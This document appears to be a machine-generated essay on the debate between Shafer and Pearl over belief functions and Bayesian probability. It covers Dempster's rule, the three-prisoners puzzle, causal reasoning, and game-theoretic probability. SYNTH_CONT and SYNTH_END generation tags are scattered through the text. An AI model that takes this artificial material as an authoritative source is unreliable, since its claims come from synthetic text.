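Shafer recalled that he and Shenoy had explained in 1986 that Pearl's scheme is a special case of theirs, because conditioning is a special case of Dempster's rule. Suppose three suspects have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and new evidence puts a mass of 1 on the set of the first two. Dempster's rule discards the 0.2 and divides the rest by 0.8, giving 0.625 and 0.375, just as conditioning does. The claim is mathematically correct, but the extra generality can mean handling far more numbers. A probability table for five yes-or-no variables has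 32 entries, while a belief function can put mass on any of more than four billion sets of those 32 combinations.

Belief functions cannot necessarily express everything a Bayesian can. Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, pointed out that a Bayesian with incomplete information can consider a family of probability distributions, whereas a user of belief functions normally works with one belief function. Suppose two coins are each fair, but nobody knows whether something links them. The statements "the first is heads", "the first is tails", "the second is heads" and "the second is tails" should each have belief 1/2. Each of the four joint outcomes should have belief 0, since any of them might be impossible. A belief function would then have to put a mass of 1/2 on each of four pairs of outcomes, for a total of 2, but its masses must add up to 1.

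### Truth or proof?

In his 1988 book, Pearl sorts researchers into three schools. Logicists handle uncertainty without numbers, mainly through nonmonotonic reasoning. Neo-calculists use numbers but think probability inadequate, so they invent new calculi. He places belief functions in this school, along with fuzzy logic and certainty factors. Neo-probabilists, Pearl's own school, keep probability and look for better ways to compute with it.

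Pearl nevertheless interpreted belief functions probabilistically, taking the belief in A to be the probability that the evidence proves A. For example, Ann's report proves that the event happened if she is reliable and proves nothing otherwise. She is reliable with probability 0.9, so the belief that the event happened is 0.9.

In the journal article, Pearl asked why anyone would want the probability of proof. An engineer deciding whether to replace a component needs to know how likely it is to be faulty, which can be quite different from how likely the tests are to prove it faulty. Pearl did find one kind of question that calls for the probability of proof. A building project's manager might ask how likely shortages are to force a change of design. But Dempster's rule discards contradictory combinations as impossible, and shortages that rule out every possible schedule can happen. The rule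 would fit only if someone asked years later whether a past decision had been unavoidable.

The difference also matters for rules. Suppose hepatitis leads to a certain complication with strength 0.9 and cirrhosis with strength 0.7, and a patient definitely has one or the other. The belief in the complication should be at least 0.7. Belief-function programs of the time usually encoded the first rule by putting 0.9 on "no hepatitis, or the complication", and encoded the second in the same way. The complication then follows only if both rules hold, so the belief in it is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. In another of Pearl's examples, replacing one broad rule with four narrower ones cut the belief from 0.63 to less than 0.06. This is a serious problem for expert systems, because making rules more detailed should not weaken their conclusion so much.

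On the main question, Shafer argued that the probability Pearl wanted sometimes does not exist. His constructive interpretation starts from games of chance, where known long-run frequencies also give fair odds and reasonable degrees of belief. Everyday evidence seldom has this form, so people have to build probabilities by comparing their evidence with such a game. A Bayesian compares the whole problem to something like a draw from an urn of known composition. A user of belief functions may compare only part of it, for example by treating a witness as a random pick from a group in which 90% are reliable. Either comparison can be good or bad, and Shafer regarded neither theory as a standard that every rational person must follow. He tried both theories on his own house in Kansas, using hints from the ceiling, the crawl space and the neighbours to judge which of two rooms was the original building.

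In his 1992 response, Shafer gives the example of Betty, who tells him that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so he believes her report to degree 0.9. He has no similar record of people reporting fallen trees, so a Bayesian would have to make up the missing figures. Shafer also dislikes Pearl's phrase "probability of provability", because it suggests an event that recurs with a known frequency. Reports from such witnesses will not prove 90% of the time that a tree has fallen on his car, since most of them will be about something else.

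The missing figures can matter a great deal. When Ann and Ben agreed, lowering their rates of false reports raised the probability of the event from 27% to 97%, while the belief stayed at 0.98. Laskey's *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), which dates from a 1987 workshop, gives two examples that lead to the same belief function but different Bayesian probabilities.

Shafer accepted that Pearl's objection is "very cogent" if we do have evidence for all these probabilities, so they disagree largely about how often we have such evidence. Pearl's position is stronger for tasks that a program repeats many times, such as testing circuits, because records can supply the numbers, while Shafer's is stronger for one-off testimony. Even with testimony, though, a lack of precise figures is a poor reason to ignore rough ones. Someone who knows that fallen trees are rare and that false reports of them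 are common should not believe Betty to degree 0.9.

### Knowledge and evidence

In his article, Pearl distinguishes knowledge, which concerns what tends to happen ("birds fly"), from evidence, which concerns what has happened in a particular case ("Tweety is a bird"). Belief about the case ("Tweety flies") comes from applying the knowledge to the evidence.

Shafer objected that this distinction fits neither ordinary usage nor the facts. Most of what he knew, such as that his shirt was white or that he was in Maine, had nothing to do with general tendencies, and evidence often includes frequencies. He also thought the distinction misleading, because it suggests that the division between prior and new evidence is given by nature. In practice the analyst chooses it, and often looks for evidence to support a prior only after the "new" evidence has arrived.

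This is a fair criticism of the idea that Bayesian analysis simply follows the order in which facts come in. It is weaker against Pearl's technical point. Pearl had offered the terms as definitions for the discussion and said that people have other kinds of knowledge too. The distinction also changes what a program concludes. If "penguins are birds" is a general rule, the program can infer that the rule about penguins is more specific than the rule about birds, so Tweety the penguin does not fly. If it is only a fact about Tweety, it adds nothing once the program knows that Tweety is both a penguin and a bird, and the probability that Tweety flies could be anything from 0 to 1. Pearl argued that belief functions cannot express this difference, and Shafer's objection to the vocabulary does not address that argument.

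### The three prisoners

The sharpest test in the exchange was an old probability puzzle. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and the other two will go free. Art gives each a 1/3 chance of being executed. The guard knows who will be, but must not reveal Art's fate. Art persuades the guard to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl.

If Art conditions on "Carl will go free", his chance of execution rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would have risen just as much if the guard had named Bob instead. So Art seems to have made his prospects worse merely by asking, which is absurd.

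He should have conditioned on what the guard said. If Bob is the victim, the guard has to name Carl, and if Carl is the victim, the guard has to name Bob. Only if Art is the victim does the guard have a choice. Let q be the chance that the guard then names Carl. After the guard names Carl, Art's chance of execution is

(1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q/(1 + q).

If q is 1/2, the answer is 1/3, and Art has learned nothing about his own fate. If the guard names Carl only when forced to, q is 0 and Art is safe. If the guard names Carl whenever possible, q is 1 and the answer is 1/2. Without any information about q, Art can say only that the answer is between 0 and 1/2.

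Dempster's rule can be applied without a value for q. The calculation starts with a mass of 1/3 on each possible victim, and the mass on Art covers both answers the guard could give. If the guard says Carl, the rule discards the mass on Carl's execution and divides the other two masses by 2/3. Art's execution then has a belief and a plausibility of 1/2, so the result doesn't show that any information is missing. If the guard says Bob, the belief in Art's execution is again 1/2. No single value of q justifies both results, because the first requires q = 1 and the second requires q = 0.

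### The sandwich principle

Pearl counted this against belief functions because it breaks what he called the sandwich principle. Under this principle, a person's degree of belief in a statement should lie between the degree they would hold if they assumed B and the degree they would hold if they assumed not-B. Here the degree of belief that Art will be executed is 1/3 before the guard speaks and 1/2 after either answer. Someone who priced bets by these numbers would sell a ticket that pays $60 if Art is executed for $20, then buy it back for $30 once the guard had spoken, losing $10 whatever the guard said. Pearl described a prisoner who is content to wait for the verdict but decides to attempt an escape after either answer.

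A second example shows that the division in Dempster's rule does not cause the problem. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich and asks Peter to guess which. Peter tosses a fair coin, guessing ham on heads and turkey on tails. Paul will get $1,000 if Peter is right, so his chance of winning is clearly 1/2, whichever sandwich Mary made. Yet before anyone reveals the sandwich, the belief that Paul will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails proves that he will. If Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, heads proves that he wins, and the belief rises to 1/2. It also rises to 1/2 if he learns that the sandwich is turkey.

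### Shafer's reply about protocols

Shafer did not defend 1/2 as Art's answer. He replied that conditioning is strictly legitimate only under a protocol, a rule fixed in advance that specifies what information may be learned and when. A game of chance has a protocol because its rules determine what the players see at each step. Everyday evidence usually has none, so anyone who conditions on it must judge that the choice of information was unbiased. The guard's choice is biased, since every permitted answer leaves Art among the possible victims. A Bayesian who ignores this bias also goes wrong, and one with no evidence about q has no good argument.

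Section 4.7 of the 1992 response applies the same reasoning to belief functions. Dempster's rule requires independent evidence, which for Shafer means, in part, that the two items interact without systematic bias. If someone chose the victim at random, the guard's habit of protecting Art's secret breaks that condition, so the rule does not apply. Adding the guard's possible answers to the frame doesn't repair this, because listing them doesn't ensure that the choice was unbiased.

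Shafer also rejected the sandwich principle as a general law. Its appeal depends on knowing in advance that one will learn either B or not-B. Nic Wilson, another contributor to the exchange, had noted that families of probability distributions also violate it. In the prisoners example, Art's chance is exactly 1/3 before the guard speaks, but between 0 and 1/2 after either answer. Each distribution in the family still obeys the principle, because for any fixed q, Art's chances after the two answers, weighted by the probability of each answer, average to 1/3.

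Pearl discussed a conditioning rule by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern that gives the full range of probabilities, but its results can change if a program takes in the evidence one piece at a time. This troubled Shafer less, because a protocol fixes the order in which the evidence is learned.

The reply defends the theory against the prisoners example, but it relies on the user to spot the problem before calculating. Shafer admitted that he could not state the ban on bias more precisely without specifying a chance mechanism for the choice of information, which would amount to supplying the missing protocol. A program that applies Dempster's rule automatically will therefore give 1/2 with no warning. A program that conditions automatically on "Carl will go free" makes the same mistake, but a Bayesian who writes down the guard's possible answers will find that q is missing and can then work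 out how much it matters.

The reply is weaker against Pearl's example of Mary's sandwich. Paul knows that he will learn either "ham" or "turkey", nothing biases what he learns, and the fair coin gives him a 1/2 chance whatever Mary's habits are. A user of belief functions could get the right answer by applying the coin's probabilities directly to whether Peter guesses correctly. That would be good constructive practice, but the user would have to see the answer first. The example therefore shows that a degree of belief in Shafer's sense can be a bad guide to betting, even when the evidence is straightforward.

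### A common scale for evidence

Pearl did think belief functions were useful for recording what an item of evidence contributes before a program combines it with a prior. For example, people who say they are "only 20% sure" of something usually mean to make the listener more confident of it, even if the listener already thought it 50% likely. Pearl proposed translating support of degree p into a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − p), which matches Heckerman's reading of certainty factors. If the program starts from an ordinary prior, multiplying by these ratios gives the same final probabilities as Dempster's rule, with less computation.

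Pearl asked why anyone would then need the rest of the theory. Shafer noted that Pearl was starting to rediscover an idea from Shafer's 1976 book, where he had measured the weight of evidence for a statement by −log(1 − p), the logarithm of Pearl's ratio.

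## What use was the book, and how have its methods fared?

Shafer later described the anthology and his replies to critics as the end of a chapter in his career. In his 2016 memoir, he wrote that the book "served a need at the time". On the book's web page, he writes that it was an excellent introduction in 1990 but became inadequate as the field expanded, and that it went out of print. The page reproduces the table of contents and five of the chapter introductions, because their pointers to earlier work may still be useful to younger readers.

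Textbooks replaced the collection as an introduction to Bayesian networks. For newcomers, *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a chapter of a later AI textbook, recommends Pearl's 1988 book and four others published between 1996 and 2009. A textbook can explain a method in one notation and in a sensible order, which is hard to do with 48 reprinted articles.

### In the classroom and in footnotes

David Schum assigned the anthology in a seminar at George Mason University on rival systems of probabilistic reasoning. By the 2003 syllabus, *IT 842*, the set text was Schum's own book, written because most works on the subject explained how to combine judgments but contained little about the evidence behind them. The anthology was still on the reading list in the 2012 syllabus, *OR 842*. In both, Schum lists it under belief functions and describes it as a comparison of Bayes with Dempster-Shafer, omitting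 its chapters on decisions, program design and logic. Schum declined to choose between the systems, comparing the question to whether one prefers a saw or a hammer.

Some researchers also used the book as a source on belief functions. *Identification and Interpretation of Belief Structure in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2017) cites Shafer's introduction to chapter 7 as if it were a separate article. It also cites the book for a paper by Shafer and Rajendra Srivastava that first appeared in an auditing journal, where few computer scientists would have seen it. *Knowledge Acquisition, Representation & Manipulation in Decision Support Systems* (2017) also cites a text by Shafer from the book.

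### Collections on a single tradition

The anthology belongs to *The Morgan Kaufmann Series in Representation and Reasoning*. O'Reilly's list of the series includes Matthew Ginsberg's *Readings in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (1987), a whole volume on a subject that takes up only part of one chapter in Shafer and Pearl's book.

Later collections covered the two editors' traditions separately. On his web page for *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer recommends *Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (2008), edited by Ronald Yager and Liping Liu. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), the book reprints at least eight of his papers, from a 1978 study of Bernoulli and Lambert to a 1992 article on audit risk. Two of them, "Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment" and the paper on axioms for local computation, are also in the 1990 anthology.

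Geffner, Dechter and Halpern (2021) did the same for Pearl in *Probabilistic and Causal Inference*, which reprints 17 papers. Ten are about causality and only four about probability. One of those four, "Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks", is also in *Readings in Uncertain Reasoning*.

Either collection is a better guide to its own tradition than the 1990 book, but the older book has the advantage of printing rival arguments together. Anyone who reads Shafer's chapter on belief functions can also read Pearl's criticism of them in the same book.

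### Pearl's turn to causality

Pearl's work on causality began before the anthology appeared, and it starts from a limitation of ordinary probability. In the burglar alarm example, learning that the alarm has sounded raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to 49%. If the owner sets the alarm off with a test button, the probability should stay at 1%. The joint distribution of burglary and alarm is not enough to distinguish the two cases. A network with an arrow from alarm to burglary could have the same distribution, and someone who read that arrow causally would expect pressing the test button to make a burglary more likely.

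Pearl therefore treated the direction of the arrows as a claim about causes. To predict the effect of setting a variable, one deletes the arrows into it, fixes its value and recalculates. If the variable is a burglar alarm, this removes the arrow from burglary to alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of a burglary.

Pearl calls these two kinds of question seeing and doing, and adds a third, imagining. For example, if there was a burglary and the alarm sounded, would it have sounded without the burglary? The alarm sounds on 95 out of 100 nights with a burglary. If burglaries do not tend to happen on nights when the alarm is unusually sensitive, it would have sounded on about one of those 100 nights without any burglary. So on at least 94 of the 95 nights when it sounded, it would have stayed silent without the burglary. The network's probabilities don't give an exact answer because they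 don't show whether the one false alarm would have fallen on one of those 95 nights.

Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. The citation, quoted by Geffner and colleagues, credits him with "the development of a calculus for probabilistic and causal reasoning". Their volume also has 17 contributions by other researchers, including chapters on causal models in machine learning, social science and psychology.

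### Are causes variables or steps?

Shafer came to causality differently, through probability trees. According to David Hand's *Review of the Art of Causal Conjecture* (1998), by 1992 Shafer had drafted three chapters of a book on computation in expert systems when he became absorbed in these trees. He wrote *The Art of Causal Conjecture* (1996) about them instead.

A probability tree shows how events can unfold, with a branch for each thing that might happen next and a probability for each branch. Shafer had argued since the 1980s that probability theory should start from such trees, because they show what happens first and what an observer learns at each stage. He drew on the same idea when he replied to Pearl, about the three prisoners, that conditioning needs a protocol.

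In the memoir, Shafer calls it superficial to treat variables as causes. He argues that causes are steps in nature's tree, meaning particular events at particular times that change the probabilities of what comes later. A variable may be the cumulative result of many small steps. A man's blood pressure at 60, for example, reflects decades of meals, illnesses and missed pills. A graph with an arrow from blood pressure to stroke treats all these steps as one cause, although some may also affect the risk of stroke in other ways.

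Pearl objected that causal relations must be like laws rather than isolated events. Shafer agreed that there are causal laws, but thought they should govern the probabilities of what happens next at each step. Relations between measured variables could then support a conjecture about the hidden steps.

Shafer's account of independence shows how such a conjecture works. Suppose there is a power cut on 10% of nights. The chance of a burglary is 5% on those nights and 1% on others. Food in the freezer has a 50% chance of spoiling if there is a cut and no chance otherwise. Overall, the probability of a burglary is 0.014 and that of spoiled food is 0.05. If the two were independent, the probability of both would be 0.0007. The actual figure is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025, more than three times as high, because a single step, whether the power is cut, changes both probabilities.

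If no step changes both probabilities, the two events are independent. At each step at most one probability changes, and its possible new values average to its old value, so the average of their product stays the same. At the end of the tree each probability is 0 or 1, and the product is 1 only if both events have happened. The probability that both happen therefore equals the product of the original probabilities.

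Two events can be independent even when they have common causes, since one shared step might make them more likely to occur together and another make them less likely to, by the same amount. Someone who finds two variables independent can therefore only conjecture that they have no common causes.

Pearl could represent the power cut equally well as a variable with arrows to burglary and to spoiled food. The two approaches differ more when the available variables are crude summaries, like blood pressure. Shafer's objection is convincing as an account of what causes are, but researchers usually have data on variables and cannot see nature's tree. Trees also grow quickly, and thirty steps with two outcomes each produce more than a billion paths. In *Glenn Shafer* (2022), a biography by friends and collaborators, Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues acknowledge that trees often require a prohibitive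 amount of computation, though they add that more applications are becoming practical.

Pearl nevertheless praised the book before publication, in an endorsement for a publisher. On Shafer's page *Reviews of The Art of Causal Conjecture*, Pearl writes that Shafer "brilliantly reverses" the habit of treating causality as an irritating diversion from probability. Pearl supports putting causality at the foundation of probability, but he does not concede that variables cannot be causes. Eddie Shoesmith, in a 1998 review on the same page, found the book full of fascinating ideas but "certainly not an easy read". Shafer himself thought it tried to do too much, and that colleagues busy with networks of variables had little reason to switch.

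### Probability as a betting game

In January 1992 Vladimir Vovk, a mathematician in Moscow, wrote to Shafer that they seemed to be moving in the same direction, and enclosed a paper that Shafer found brilliant and "totally mystifying". The two later wrote *Probability and Finance* (2001) and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019), which base probability on a game with three players. Forecaster sets prices for bets, Skeptic decides how to bet, and Reality decides the outcomes. Skeptic discredits the forecasts by multiplying the money at risk by a large factor.

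Suppose Forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every day, and Skeptic starts with $1 and always bets 40% of the current total on rain at even odds. A wet day multiplies the money by 1.4 and a dry day by 0.6. If 35 of the first 50 days are wet, Skeptic has about $61. If the forecasts were right, the chance of ever turning $1 into $61 with fair bets would be at most 1 in 61, so Skeptic's winnings are strong evidence against them. The test needs only a price for each day's bet, announced before that day's weather, rather than a complete probability model from Forecaster.

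Shafer later applied this idea to belief functions. If we still believe that Ann is reliable with probability 0.9 after hearing her report, we are judging that no simple betting strategy would make a large profit at those odds. This gives the number a clearer meaning. It does not answer Pearl's main objection, because the bets are about Ann's reliability and Pearl had complained that a degree of belief can be a bad price for a bet on the event itself.

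Shafer also wrote *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005) with Vovk and Alex Gammerman. It covers conformal prediction, a way to attach a margin of error to the output of any prediction program, including a neural network. In a simple version, the user runs the program on 99 new cases with known answers and ranks the errors by size. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 90% chance that it will be no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99. The guarantee needs no prior, but it is an average over cases, so the program may do much worse on a particular kind of case. Shafer retired from teaching in 2025 and is completing an introduction to game-theoretic statistics.

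### The methods since 1990

Bayesian methods became much more common in statistics, where researchers developed ways to compute with models too complex for the older frequentist techniques. Meanwhile, interest declined in what a probability means, the question that opens the anthology. In 2016 Shafer observed that discussion of computation had displaced discussion of foundations among Bayesian statisticians and at the Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence meetings.

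The old difficulty about priors came back in these larger models. Suppose a statistician knows little about 100 quantities and gives each an independent bell-shaped prior, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. Each prior is fairly vague, but together they imply with 95% probability that the root-mean-square size of the quantities lies between 8.6 and 11.4, a strong opinion that the statistician may not hold. Shafer reported that such problems were leading some statisticians to reconsider belief functions and related methods, which American statisticians had largely ignored for decades.

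Fuzzy methods, to which the anthology gave little space, spread quickly. In his syllabuses, Schum put the number of publications on fuzzy matters since 1965 at over 15,000 in 2003 and over 20,000 in 2012. Publication counts don't measure merit, but Shafer wrote in his foreword to a 1994 collection on belief functions that fuzzy reasoning had been "remarkably successful in applications". He wrote that probability had been less widely useful but had stronger claims as a standard for reasoning. He saw belief functions as a bridge between the two and thought that system builders should choose a method case by case.

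Belief functions have been used in fields that combine reports from imperfect sources. John Lowrance, one of the first AI researchers to adopt them, developed a system that US intelligence agencies came to use widely. Analysts rate their evidence on a simple scale, and the program combines the ratings by Dempster's rule. Auditors face a similar problem, because most of their evidence doesn't come from statistical samples. In a 2025 lecture, Pichon also listed machine learning, medicine, defence and climate change among the areas of application, though the list doesn't show that belief functions outperform probability in any of them. The lecture was part of the seventh in a series of schools on belief functions, so the theory still attracts students.

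The theory has changed since the anthology appeared. Philippe Smets, who led much of the European work until his death in 2005, preferred to keep the conflict that Dempster's rule divides out. When Ann and Ben contradict each other, his version retains the 0.72 as a measure of conflict. A large conflict is a sign that an assumption may be wrong, for example that both witnesses are reliable. The measure would be less helpful with the three prisoners, because the conflict when the guard names Carl is 1/3 whether or not the guard's choice was biased. It therefore can't be used to detect the bias that Shafer blamed for the wrong answer.
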